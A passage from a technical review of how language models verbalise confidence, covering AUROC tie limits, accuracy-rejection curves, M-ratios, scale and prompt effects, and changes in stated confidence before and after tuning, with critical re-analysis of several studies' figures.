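*Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) notes that AUROC stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the confidence scores. If tuning made a model write 95 where it used to write 80 and 90 where it used to write 60, its AUROC would not change, but it would usually fall if the model wrote 95 in both cases.

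Ties also limit how high AUROC can go. Suppose a share $r$ of the right answers and a share $w$ of the wrong answers have the highest stated value. Wrong answers there can at best tie with a right one, so

$$\text{AUROC} \le 1 - w + \tfrac{1}{2}rw$$

Dai and Wang published enough detail to check their results against this limit. On MMLU, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 66.1% of its answers, and 83% of those were correct, compared with 82% overall. That makes $r$ about 0.67 and $w$ about 0.62, so AUROC cannot exceed 0.59. The limits for GSM8K and TruthfulQA are 0.63 and 0.64, but Dai and Wang report an average AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini across the three datasets. For Qwen3-30B, whose most common confidence was also 100, they report an average of 0.74, while the average limit is 0.69. Counting ties as wins would raise Gemini's average limit to 0.83, so they may have made that mistake.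 Either way, these figures do not support their conclusion that heavily clustered confidence still ranks answers fairly well.

### Accuracy–rejection curves

Someone who uses stated confidence to decide which answers to reject wants to know how accurate the remaining ones are. An accuracy–rejection curve plots this accuracy against the share of answers rejected, starting with the least confident. For the invented model, the curve has only a few points. Accuracy is 81% with nothing rejected, 86% without the 70s, and 80% without the 70s and 90s. The same thing happens with real models. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B reached 97.9% accuracy on SST-2 when they rejected 23.6% of its answers. To get past 98%, they had to reject 39.7%, because no stated value lay in between.

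The area under the curve summarises it in one number, but this number depends on how one joins the points. Straight lines represent accuracy as changing gradually between thresholds, while steps hold it constant until the next threshold. By convention, accuracy is 100% when every answer has been rejected, so with straight lines the last segment rises to 100% for any model.

For the invented model, that last stretch runs from 40% rejected to 100%. The area is 0.87 with straight lines and 0.82 with steps. A model with the same 81% accuracy that wrote the same number after every answer would get 0.91 with straight lines and 0.81 with steps. Using straight lines would therefore rank a constant confidence, which gives no information about which answers are right, above the invented model's confidence, which gives a little.

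Merdjanovska and colleagues found this kind of reversal in real data. They compared five confidence measures for Qwen3-32B, averaged over four classification datasets.

| Measure | Area, straight lines | Area, steps | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four answers | 0.808 (1st) | 0.683 (5th) | 0.573 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 (2nd) | 0.713 (4th) | 0.661 |
| Stated confidence, two guesses | 0.757 (3rd) | 0.731 (2nd) | 0.689 |
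| Average of four stated values | 0.741 (4th) | 0.734 (1st) | 0.678 |
| Token-probability confidence | 0.723 (5th) | 0.723 (3rd) | 0.623 |

Agreement fell from first place to last, and did the same among the four measures tested on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It takes very few values because it uses only four samples, so much of its curve is the artificial climb to 100%. Token-probability confidence has almost no ties, and the area under its curve did not change. Random confidence scored 0.652, which should be close to the average accuracy. If it is, a constant confidence would score about 0.83 with straight-line interpolation, more than any of the five measures.

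The team recommends drawing the curve in steps because straight lines assume gradual improvement between thresholds. That assumption is fairly harmless in the middle of the curve, where a system can reject a random part of a tied group and get an accuracy in between. In the invented example, nearly all of the inflation comes from the last segment. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) also removes the inflation, by putting tied answers in random order and averaging over the possible orders.

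ROC analysis uses straight lines between points, according to *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, although the team describes steps as the default for AUROC. Straight lines give ties the same half credit as the formula above. Steps would be the wrong choice because they could count every tie as a loss, which would lower the invented model's AUROC from 0.54 to 0.33.

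### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

AUROC also depends on how good the model is at the task itself. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, offers a way to correct for this. Suppose a model has to decide whether film reviews are positive or negative. In the theory, each review produces a single internal quantity $x$, which follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a higher mean for positive reviews. The model answers "positive" if $x$ is above some cut-off. The distance between the two means, $d'$, measures how well it can tell the two kinds apart:

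$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of positive reviews the model calls positive, $F$ is the share of negative reviews it calls positive, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. With $H = 0.84$ and $F = 0.16$, $d'$ is about 2.

An ideal observer bases its confidence on the distance between $x$ and the cut-off, since it is most likely to misjudge reviews near the cut-off. If $d' = 1$ and the cut-off is halfway between the means, this observer gets 69% of reviews right and has an AUROC of about 0.66. If $d' = 2$, it gets 84% right and has an AUROC of about 0.80. Both observers use all the information they have, so the difference in AUROC comes entirely from the task.

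*Meta-d′* is the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Researchers estimate it by fitting a signal detection model to the distribution of ratings for right and wrong answers, as *HMeta-d* describes. The *M-ratio* is meta-d′ divided by $d'$. A ratio of 1 means that confidence captures all the information behind the decision, and a lower ratio means that some is lost. The ratio can exceed 1 if confidence draws on information that the decision did not.

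Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied this to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. They used three two-choice tasks, with 10,000 to 20,000 trials each and confidence ratings from 1 to 5. M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. AUROC closely followed $d'$, with a rank correlation of 0.9. In one comparison, DeepSeek judging sentiment had a higher AUROC but a lower M-ratio than Mistral telling spoken from written sentences.

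The correction depends on strong assumptions: the task has two possible answers, the internal quantity is normally distributed with the same variance for both, and the confidence ratings are comparable with the decision. *Measuring metacognitive performance* found that even in studies of people, for whom the method was designed, the M-ratio depends somewhat on task performance and has poor test–retest reliability. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* found no alternative that was clearly better.

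Open questions such as "What is the capital of Australia?" don't fit this design because there is no second kind of stimulus. Some researchers use right and wrong answers instead. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) explains that $d'$ and meta-$d'$ then come from the same table of correctness by confidence, which keeps the M-ratio near 1 by construction. Departures from 1 reflect unequal variances, not how much information is lost in the confidence ratings.

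Cacioli had used the M-ratio in an earlier version of that paper and replaced it with the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\ \text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

Here $H$ is entropy and $I$ is mutual information, the drop in entropy once the confidence is known. The invented set scores 0.15. Like resolution, this measure ignores direction, and small samples inflate it. On Cacioli's data, which covered four open models and two sets of factual questions, it ranked the models in the same order as AUROC.

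Another Cacioli study, *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), is sometimes useful as a warning about the M-ratio, though its evidence is weaker than it first appears. Cacioli ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same 3,000 trivia questions with its weights compressed to about five bits and with its weights stored at 16 bits. He measured confidence as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, not as a stated number.

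| Subject | M-ratio, compressed | M-ratio, 16-bit | AUROC, compressed | AUROC, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.606 | 1.542 | 0.710 | 0.680 |
| History | 0.615 | 0.470 | 0.669 | 0.672 |
| Geography | 1.210 | 0.798 | 0.629 | 0.668 |
| Science | 1.352 | 1.436 | 0.619 | 0.643 |

The four subjects kept the same order by AUROC, but by M-ratio arts went from last to first. Cacioli gives the rank correlation between the two M-ratio columns as 0.00, although the printed values give −0.2. The conclusion that compression reshaped the model's self-assessment is too strong, because all the $d'$ values were below 0.9 and dividing by a small, noisy number gives an unstable ratio. The model also sampled its answers at temperature 1, so a second run in the same format would have differed too. Cacioli's own objection about open questions also applies here. The study does show that an M-ratio can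 change a lot while AUROC hardly changes.

The M-ratios from Dai and Wang have a more basic problem. They define $d'$ and meta-d′ by the same expression,

$$\Phi^{-1}\big(P(c > t \mid \text{right})\big) - \Phi^{-1}\big(P(c > t \mid \text{wrong})\big)$$

where only the threshold $t$ may differ. In the standard definition, $d'$ comes from the answers to the task and does not involve confidence at all. Under the printed formulas, the M-ratio is exactly 1 if the two thresholds are equal. Otherwise it compares how well confidence separates right from wrong answers at one threshold with how well it does so at another. With clustered values that can vary wildly. Leaving aside a small correction for extreme proportions, the expression gives 1.17 for the invented set at a threshold of 0.8 and −0.10 at 0.9.

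Their code may do something more standard, but the results are still odd. Dividing each model's meta-d′ by its M-ratio recovers the $d'$ they used, which lies between 1.92 and 2.01 for all six models, although their accuracy ranges from 68% to 81%. A real measure of task performance should vary more than that. Their M-ratio is in effect meta-d′ divided by two, so it does not correct for differences in task performance. A higher M-ratio for one confidence scale than another therefore shows, at most, that confidence separated right from wrong answers better at the chosen thresholds.

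### Comparing stated and token-probability confidence

Studies disagree about whether stated or token-probability confidence is better, perhaps partly because they measure token-probability confidence differently. Kim and Kang tested five open instruction-tuned models on each of four question sets. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed, and varied the prompt after which they read the answer's token probabilities. They used the geometric mean of these probabilities as the token-probability confidence, which removes the effect of answer length.

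One prompt was just the question followed by "Answer:". Another was the original prompt, which had asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. The averages over the 20 combinations were:

| | Stated | Token probability, bare question | Token probability, original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.433 | 0.309 | 0.308 |
| AUROC | 0.702 | 0.568 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence has a higher AUROC than the token probabilities when those are read after the bare question, but a lower one when they are read after the original prompt. Changing the prompt shifted the AUROC difference between the two signals by 0.189 on average, more than the average size of the difference after the bare question (0.145). For ECE, the average shift was 0.287, and the average size of the difference after the bare question was 0.304. Under each measure, the better signal switched in 8 of the 20 combinations,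 counting only switches that the confidence intervals clearly supported.

Average token-probability confidence was 0.149 after the bare question, where it was mostly too low, and 0.732 after the original prompt, where it was too high in all 20 combinations. The average ECEs are nearly identical because these errors were similar in size and ECE doesn't measure their direction.

Most of the shift came from the instruction to give only a short guess, not from asking for confidence. That instruction alone changed the AUROC difference from 0.153 in favour of stated confidence to 0.019 in favour of token probability. When Kim and Kang required exact matches with the reference answer, the ECE difference also moved, by 0.181 after the bare question but by only 0.005 after the original prompt.

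These results help explain why earlier studies disagree. Ni et al. found token-probability confidence better, but they read it after a prompt that also asked for confidence, the kind of setting that favours it here. Tian and colleagues, who usually found stated confidence better, used the share of matching samples instead of token probabilities. Each result holds for its own way of measuring confidence. In base models the shift was smaller and its direction under AUROC was mixed, so a comparison of models before and after tuning could also depend on the prompt.

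### A minimum set of scores

For each model and dataset, a study of stated confidence should report at least:

- the number of answers and the number of right answers at each common value, with rare values grouped
- accuracy and average confidence
- ECE with one bin per common value, or with the bin edges stated
- the Brier score and its three parts, next to the score for a constant equal to the accuracy
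- AUROC with ties counted as half, and the share of pairs that are tied
- the accuracy and rejection rate at each usable threshold, if the numbers are meant for filtering answers

The first item matters most because readers can use it to recompute nearly everything else and to spot impossible results. For a saturated model, it is a table of a few rows. All the scores need intervals because the few answers away from the dominant value carry most of the information. Researchers can get these intervals by resampling questions. An M-ratio belongs in the set only for two-choice tasks, with $d'$ computed from the answers. Comparisons with token-probability confidence also need the full prompt used to read the probabilities.

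## How the scale and the wording of the request shape the numbers

A number between 0 and 100 is only one of the things a prompt can ask for. Dai and Wang tried other ranges and kept the rest of the prompt the same. Every prompt said that the lowest number in the range, $l$, means no confidence at all and the highest, $u$, means absolute certainty. A model that followed this instruction and had an estimate $e$ of its chance of being right would write the integer nearest to

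$$c = l + e\,(u-l)$$

To compare ranges, they reversed the formula and put every reply on a common scale from 0 to 1:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{c-l}{u-l}$$

If a model follows the instruction, a new range changes the numerals it writes but leaves $\hat{c}$ as it was, apart from rounding.

### The number of steps

Five of the ranges start at 0 and end at 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Rounding should remove some detail from a model's stated confidence on 0–5 and almost none on 0–50. Confidence should therefore separate right from wrong answers better as the steps get finer, until the improvement levels off.

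The average M-ratio over seven models rose from 0.70 on the 0–5 scale to 0.77 on 0–10 and 0.82 on 0–20, then fell to 0.77 on 0–50 and 0.76 on 0–100. In this study, the M-ratio measures no more than how well confidence separates right from wrong answers at a chosen threshold. The 0–20 scale was the best for every model, and its lead over 0–100 ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5.2 to 0.08 for Llama-3-8B. Accuracy hardly changed between scales.

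Finer resolution can't explain the 0–20 scale's lead. The scale has 21 values, one for each multiple of five from 0 to 100, and the models already gave multiples of five in 89% to 97% of their replies when they had 101 integers to choose from. A model that only rescaled its usual replies would write 19 for 95 and 18 for 90, and its confidence would be about as informative as before.

GPT-5.2 does not seem to have converted its usual 0–100 scores to the 0–20 scale. On 0–100, it wrote 95 after 41% of its MMLU answers. If those had become 19s, at most 59% of its replies on 0–20 could have been multiples of five, but 61% were. The margin is small, but it would be larger if the model's 90s had also become 18s. The model still favored round numbers, even though the multiples of five on 0–20 correspond to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. This wider spacing might help by making the model choose between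 15 and 20 where it would otherwise write 95.

The choice of thresholds is another possible explanation. Dai and Wang counted a reply as high confidence if $\hat{c}$ was above 0.9, or above 0.95 in a second version. With the 0.9 threshold, only the top number counts as high on the 0–5 and 0–10 scales, while 19 and 20 count on 0–20, and 91 to 100 count on 0–100. Changing the range can therefore change the M-ratio even if the confidence is no more informative.

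The calibration results have a similar weakness. With ten bins of equal width, switching from a 0–100 scale to a 0–20 scale lowered ECE on MMLU by 0.028 for GPT-5.2 and 0.033 for LLaMA-4-Maverick. With equal numbers of answers in each bin, ECE fell by only 0.003 for each model. Most of the apparent improvement depends on where the bin edges lie.

The printed entropies don't help either. Natural logarithms would explain several of the impossibly low entropies for the 0–100 scale, but would make some of those for the 0–20 scale impossibly high. For example, LLaMA-4-Maverick's entropy at temperature 1 is 3.35, but the maximum for 21 possible scores is 3.04 in natural units.

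Dai and Wang also found that GPT-5.2's gain of 0.03 stayed the same at three temperatures, when the prompt told the model to act as a calibrated forecaster, and when the prompt swapped the endpoints so that the lowest number meant certainty. The swap doesn't show whether the model uses the labels, because the M-ratio of 0.91 on the swapped 0–100 range has two possible explanations. Either the model followed the new labels and Dai and Wang flipped its replies back before scoring them, or the model ignored the labels and they scored the replies unchanged. They recommend 0–20 as an alternative to 0–100. It probably does no harm, but the evidence that it helps is weak.

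### A raised lower bound

Another set of ranges kept 100 at the top and raised the bottom to 20, 40 and then 60. On 60–100, an estimate of 50% should be written as 80, and an estimate of 95% as 98, so replies close to 100 are not in themselves a failure. The share of the range that the central 90% of replies cover is more informative. This share should stay constant if the model follows the instruction. If the model gives the same replies as it would on 0–100, the share should be two and a half times as large on 60–100.

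| Model | 0–100 | 20–100 | 40–100 | 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 12.4% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.9% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 4.8% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 10.5% | 11.8% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 9.2% | 10.1% | 7.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.1% | 7.4% | 6.2% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.8% | 6.5% | 4.8% | 3.1% |

On the 60–100 scale, the share fell for every model, which neither account predicts. The range of GPT-5.2's central replies narrowed from about 12 points to about 3, and Qwen3-30B's narrowed to just over 1. The replies clustered near the top of the scale. When replies are almost constant, ECE is close to the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so GPT-5.2's ECE of 0.16 implies an average reply of about 99.

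A preference for round numerals could cause some of this bunching. Following the instruction on the 60–100 scale requires numbers like 96 and 98, which the models rarely write. If they rounded to the nearest multiple of five instead, every estimate above 94% would become 100. A preference for the top of any scale would have much the same effect, and these results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

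The M-ratio also fell on the 60–100 scale, from 0.92 to 0.69 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.62 to 0.43 for Qwen3-30B. Fixed thresholds may exaggerate the drop, because a reply of 95 has a $\hat{c}$ of 0.95 on the usual range but 0.875 on 60–100, which moves it from the high group to the low one.

### Irregular ranges

The last set of ranges separates the two preferences better because most of its endpoints are not round numbers. The table shows what a model should write for an estimate of 95%, how many of the allowed integers are multiples of five, and what the six models did.

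| Range | Reply for 95% | Multiples of five among allowed integers | Multiples of five among replies | Replies out of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 95 | 21% | 89–97% | about 0% |
| 0–97 | 92 | 20% | 85–94% | 0.4–1.2% |
| 0–73 | 69 | 20% | 71–83% | 1.8–5.8% |
| 7–79 | 75 | 19% | 70–81% | 2.1–6.1% |
| 14–86 | 82 | 21% | 69–80% | 2.4–6.5% |
| 3–38 | 36 | 19% | 58–68% | 8.6–21.2% |

The figures for the 3–38 range probably understate the preference for round numbers, because Dai and Wang counted multiples of five only if they were within the range. A reply of 90 went in the last column, with the other out-of-range replies. Qwen3-30B had the highest rates in both columns, and if most of its out-of-range replies were also round, nearly 90% of all its replies were round.

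The strongest evidence that the models favor round numbers comes from the smallest change to the scale, which lowered the maximum from 100 to 97. On the 0–100 scale, Gemini wrote 100 after 68% of its answers. On the 0–97 scale, the prompt defined 97 as absolute certainty, so those answers should have received 97. At most 32% of its replies would then have been multiples of five, but the actual share was 94%. For Qwen3-30B, the limit was 44% and the actual share was 93%. Both models must have replaced most of their 100s with another multiple of five, presumably 95.

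Dai and Wang make a weaker argument from the same pair of ranges. Every model's M-ratio was 0.02 lower on 0–97, and they conclude that 100 is an especially strong anchor. Their count of out-of-range replies can't confirm this, because they accepted replies that missed the range by up to 5% of its width, so a reply of 100 on 0–97 would have counted as valid.

These results show that tuned models tend to state their confidence in round numbers, even when the scale makes round numbers a poor fit. They don't show why, since every model in the study was tuned. Dai and Wang attribute the habit to the frequency of numerals in pretraining text, citing a correlation above 0.9 between the token probability on multiples of five and the share of replies that are multiples of five. But the replies are sampled from those same probabilities, so the correlation would be high whatever the cause.

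### Number preferences in base models

If models favored round numbers simply because those numbers are common in text, base models should favor them in other tasks too. Asking for a random number tests this without involving confidence. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked 15 base models and their instruction-tuned versions for a random integer between 1 and some maximum. For each integer, Ansari added up the probabilities that the model would write one of its common spellings and then stop, rather than sampling replies. Without the stopping condition, the probability of "1" would include the probability of "17".

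The table gives medians for the range 1–100. A value of 1.00 means no preference. The top two rows compare each group with its share under a uniform choice, and leave out 100. The bottom two compare each endpoint with the average number between them.

| | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Multiples of ten | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Other multiples of five | 1.10 | 0.16 |
| The number 1 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
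| The number 100 | 0.41 | 0.00 |

Base models had little preference for or against round numbers. Tuned models avoided round numbers and both endpoints, which is the opposite of what they do when they state their confidence. The contrast appears within one model, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which is in Ansari's set and which Cacioli found writing 95 or more after most answers.

Whether tuned models favour round numbers therefore depends on what the number is for. *CBEval* (2024) found that models grading student essays favoured multiples of five, most often 65 out of 100. Models seem to favour round numbers when they give scores or grades, and the grade of 65 shows that those numbers need not be high.

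The frequency of digits in pretraining text is a poor explanation on its own for the confidence numbers models state. *Benford's Curse* (2025) tested six open models on problems whose correct answers contain every digit equally often, and found a bias towards small digits that closely follows their frequency in pretraining text. Stated confidence mostly starts with a 9, so if this bias affects it at all, something stronger overrides it.

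Tuning made the random numbers less uniform in all 15 of Ansari's pairs, sometimes to an extreme degree. On the range 1–30, Gemma-3-4B went from nearly uniform to choosing 17 with a probability of almost 1. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared training stages by drawing 1,500 numbers between 0 and 10 from each model, using Llama-3.1 and its Tülu 3 versions. The base models were closest to uniform, although 7 was already their most common choice. All the tuned versions favoured 7 much more strongly. The SFT version was the most uniform of these, so at least in this task, the later stages narrowed the choice further.

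Tuning appears to exaggerate the base model's existing preference for the number 7, but this pattern does not hold on Ansari's larger ranges. On the range 1–30, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B preferred 17, while the tuned version put 99% of its probability on 15.

Such strong preferences can also depend on small details of the prompt. Ansari found that the tuned Qwen3-8B gave 17 a probability of about 0.98 when asked for a random integer between 1 and 30. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, asked for a number in the same range, let the model write its own lead-in, and got 0.53 for 15 and 0.47 for 17. They counted valid answers slightly differently, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. They leave open whether such preferences come from training, and at what stage.

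Ansari's comparison is limited to models of at most 8 billion parameters, and the base models saw two worked examples while the tuned models got a chat prompt. More importantly, a random number is not a confidence rating. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked base models for their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. Smaller models' ratings often clustered around 8 or 10, while larger models' ratings varied more. Clustering can therefore exist before tuning, although these models also saw two examples with confidence scores and may have copied them. A scale from 0 to 10 also provides little evidence about the use of multiples of five.

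Average confidence doesn't show how the individual replies are spread. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found that Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, rose from 49% before tuning to 90% after. An average of 49% could come from a model that always writes a number near 50, one that writes 0 about half the time and 100 the rest, or one that uses the whole scale.

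A direct test would give both the 0–100 and 0–97 requests to the base, SFT and preference-tuned checkpoints of one model. If the base model also avoided 97, the pattern would predate tuning. If the pattern appeared only at a later checkpoint, that stage of tuning would have caused it.

### Words, abstention and numbers

A prompt can also avoid numbers altogether. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) compares three ways of expressing uncertainty in one model, Qwen3-4B, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. The test uses 450 short stories about hidden objects. In a typical story, a stamp is in a yellow, a white or a black case, and the reader learns that it is not in the black one. The question is whether it is in the yellow case. The evidence leaves the answer open in 300 of the stories, as in this example, and settles it in the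 other 150.

For the verbal version, the researchers started the model's reply with "The stamp", so that it had to continue with a word like "is" or "might". For the abstention version, they told it to answer "I don't know" if the answer could not be determined. For the numerical version, they asked for a confidence score from 1 (uncertain) to 5 (certain). The model was wrongly certain in 14% of the uncertain stories with words, 27% with abstention and 80% with numbers.

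The scoring was lenient towards numbers, because only a 5 counted as certain and even a 4 would have passed as an expression of uncertainty. The request was less fair, because it asked how confident the model was about "the answer to the yes/no question", but the model gave only a score and never an answer. A model that correctly recognised that the story leaves the question open could reasonably write 5, meaning that it was sure of this. Some of the 80% may therefore reflect an ambiguous prompt.

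The three versions also differed in guidance, since only the abstention prompt told the model what to do when the evidence was insufficient. The result is therefore good evidence that the form of the request matters a great deal for this model, but weaker evidence that asking for numbers in itself makes it overconfident.

Another experiment suggests that the model's confidence score is harder to change than its wording. Mazzaccara and colleagues identified 20 internal features that push the model towards words like "might", and tripled their strength in the cases where it had been wrongly certain. This turned 30 of 82 wrong commitments into "I don't know", but lowered only 1 of 241 scores below 5. In those 241 cases, the model had given the token "5" an average probability of 0.95.

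### The wording of the request

Even two versions of the same scale can give different results, although a confidence of 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1 means the same as 85 on a scale from 0 to 100. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested both scales with four Llama models that judge which of two responses is better. They also varied whether the prompt encouraged the model to mention its doubts while reasoning. They measured miscalibration with the Kuiper statistic, which is the largest over- or underconfidence that accumulates across any run of answers sorted by confidence, so lower is better.

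| Model | Doubts encouraged: 0–1 | Doubts encouraged: 0–100 | Not encouraged: 0–1 | Not encouraged: 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.148 | 0.145 | 0.199 | 0.178 |
| Llama 70B, trained as a judge | 0.157 | 0.162 | 0.182 | 0.200 |
| Llama 8B | 0.188 | 0.143 | 0.263 | 0.203 |
| Llama 8B, trained as a judge | 0.262 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.171 |

The 0–100 scale did better in six of the eight comparisons, but did worse both times for the 70B model trained as a judge. Encouraging doubts also helped in six of eight comparisons. That result is confounded, because the prompt that encouraged doubts gave 50 as its example of a confidence score and the other prompt gave 30, and these examples could have influenced the replies directly.

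Zhang and colleagues varied the confidence scores in the worked examples and found that scores that were close together but not identical worked better than identical ones. They also found that putting remarks such as praise or criticism before the question raised stated confidence without making it track the model's token probabilities any better. The best wording may also depend on the model. Yang and colleagues found that very small models did better with simple requests, while large models did better with more elaborate ones.

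*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) is the broadest check, an audit of 15 open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Its results on confidence focus on five instruction-tuned models. Karmakar and Chatterjee worded each task in five ways and used 500 questions for every combination of model, dataset and wording. After the model answered, they asked for its confidence in a separate request, either as a decimal from 0 to 1 or as a percentage.

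The models remained overconfident on hard questions despite these changes. On MMLU-Pro, where the five models got only 16% to 29% of answers right, average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. It was still above accuracy for every model when the request used percentages, and for four of the five the gap changed by less than 10 points. These models therefore state high confidence under more than one prompt, though the exact level may depend on the prompt.

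Wording had a larger effect on accuracy, which also affects calibration. Moving the instruction away from the text lowered accuracy for all five models on each of two simple classification tasks, by 6 to 47 points. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 75% to 28% when sorting news stories by topic. If it had stated 95% confidence in every answer under both wordings, its overconfidence would have grown from 20 points to 67.

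Some replies contained no readable confidence. With one paraphrase of the task, Mistral-7B gave one in only 0.2% of replies on SST-2, 0.6% on the news task and 4.6% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. With three other wordings, the rate ranged from 29% to 100% and exceeded 80% in 12 of 15 cases. Averaging across wordings would give 60% to 70% and hide the first wording's failure, so Karmakar and Chatterjee report the rate for each combination separately and exclude those below 80% from their calibration averages.

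Excluding prompts for which a model gave only a handful of readable replies keeps those few from representing hundreds of missing ones, but it also means that the averages for different models cover different prompts.

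## Comparing models before and after tuning

Nearly all the results on stated confidence so far come from models that developers had already tuned. Researchers can study what tuning contributes by asking the same questions of a model's checkpoints from before and after a training stage. Both checkpoints have the same architecture and pretraining text, so these cannot explain a difference in stated confidence.

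Comparing a base model with its released chat version shows the combined effect of all the tuning stages on stated confidence, while comparing an SFT checkpoint with the PPO or DPO model trained from it isolates the effect of preference tuning.

### Preference tuning on its own

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared two SFT models with their preference-tuned versions: a Llama-3-8B model before and after PPO, and Tulu-2-7B before and after DPO. The models answered questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The SFT models' ratings were spread broadly, while the preference-tuned models' ratings were concentrated near the top of the scale. Results were similar on five other datasets. Leng and colleagues attribute the shift to reward models that give higher scores to responses with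 high stated confidence.

Stated confidence can be higher and less spread out after tuning without being less well calibrated. The team also ran PPO on the Llama SFT model themselves. The table shows their results before and after PPO, when the model answered without reasoning first.

| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 12.2% → 11.0% | 0.861 → 0.884 | 0.518 → 0.502 |
| SciQ | 87.3% → 91.1% | 0.093 → 0.068 | 0.607 → 0.651 |
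| CommonsenseQA | 71.8% → 76.4% | 0.208 → 0.173 | 0.589 → 0.582 |
| TruthfulQA | 41.1% → 46.5% | 0.461 → 0.425 | 0.551 → 0.544 |
| Object counting | 48.3% → 49.1% | 0.505 → 0.508 | 0.521 → 0.499 |
| Professional knowledge | 48.0% → 50.5% | 0.431 → 0.408 | 0.518 → 0.494 |

Leng and colleagues write that PPO made calibration worse, but here ECE fell on four of the six datasets, the same four where accuracy rose by more than two points. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding ECE and accuracy gives its average confidence. By that calculation, PPO raised average confidence by less than two points on every dataset. The true rise could be larger, because a broad distribution may include some underconfident answers.

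On GSM8K, the SFT model's stated confidence could hardly rise any further even before preference tuning. Its ECE of 0.861 with 12% accuracy implies an average confidence of about 98%, unless the few answers it rated low were mostly right.

Results for other pairs in the study are also mixed. With Mistral-7B, PPO raised ECE on five of six datasets, though never by more than 0.017. For a different Llama-3-8B SFT model, DPO lowered ECE on four of six datasets and raised AUROC on five. On CommonsenseQA, that model's accuracy rose from 55% to 69% and its ECE fell from 0.391 to 0.301. The evidence that preference tuning raises confidence ratings is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harms calibration.

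Some of the width of the distributions before tuning comes from random variation in how a model replies to the same question, because each model gave only one rating per question, sampled at temperature 1. Tuning tends to reduce this variation. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) followed Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, from SFT through reinforcement learning and found that the entropy of its outputs fell steadily.

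Suppose an SFT model gives the rating 9 a probability of 50%, 7 a probability of 30% and 5 a probability of 20% on every question. Its average rating is 7.6. A simple way to represent sharpening is to square the probabilities and rescale them to add up to one, which gives about 66%, 24% and 11%. The average rises to 8.1 and the histogram narrows, but 9 is the most probable rating both before and after sharpening, so the model would write 9 every time under greedy decoding in both cases.

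The Llama SFT model's low AUROC, between 0.52 and 0.61, would fit this explanation, since random variation does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Repeating the comparison with greedy decoding, or averaging several ratings per question, would show how much of the lost spread was noise.

### Base models and their chat versions

Released chat models are used with a chat format, a template of markers that separates the user's messages from the model's. Comparing a base model with a chat model therefore usually changes both the weights and the format. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated these two changes by running each tuned model with and without its format. They tested six pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU questions, using two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3.

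The first comparison used the token probabilities of the options A to D. Average ECE was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the tuned models without the chat format and 0.220 with it. The increase from tuning ranged from 0.02 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.32 for Gemma 3 4B. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, and the chat format added another 1.1.

To measure stated confidence, the team showed each model a question with one of its four options as the answer and asked how confident it was, from 0% to 100%, that the answer was correct. They repeated this for each option. The table gives the ECE. For the last column, the prompt put the answer in the user's message instead of the model's own.

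| Model | Base | Tuned, no chat format | Tuned, chat format | Chat format, user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.348 | 0.649 | 0.513 | 0.437 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.173 | 0.214 | 0.414 | 0.394 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.454 | 0.585 | 0.654 | 0.461 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.404 | 0.584 | 0.676 | 0.329 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.456 | 0.713 | 0.713 | 0.592 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.521 | 0.547 | 0.677 | 0.362 |
| Average | 0.393 | 0.549 | 0.608 | 0.429 |

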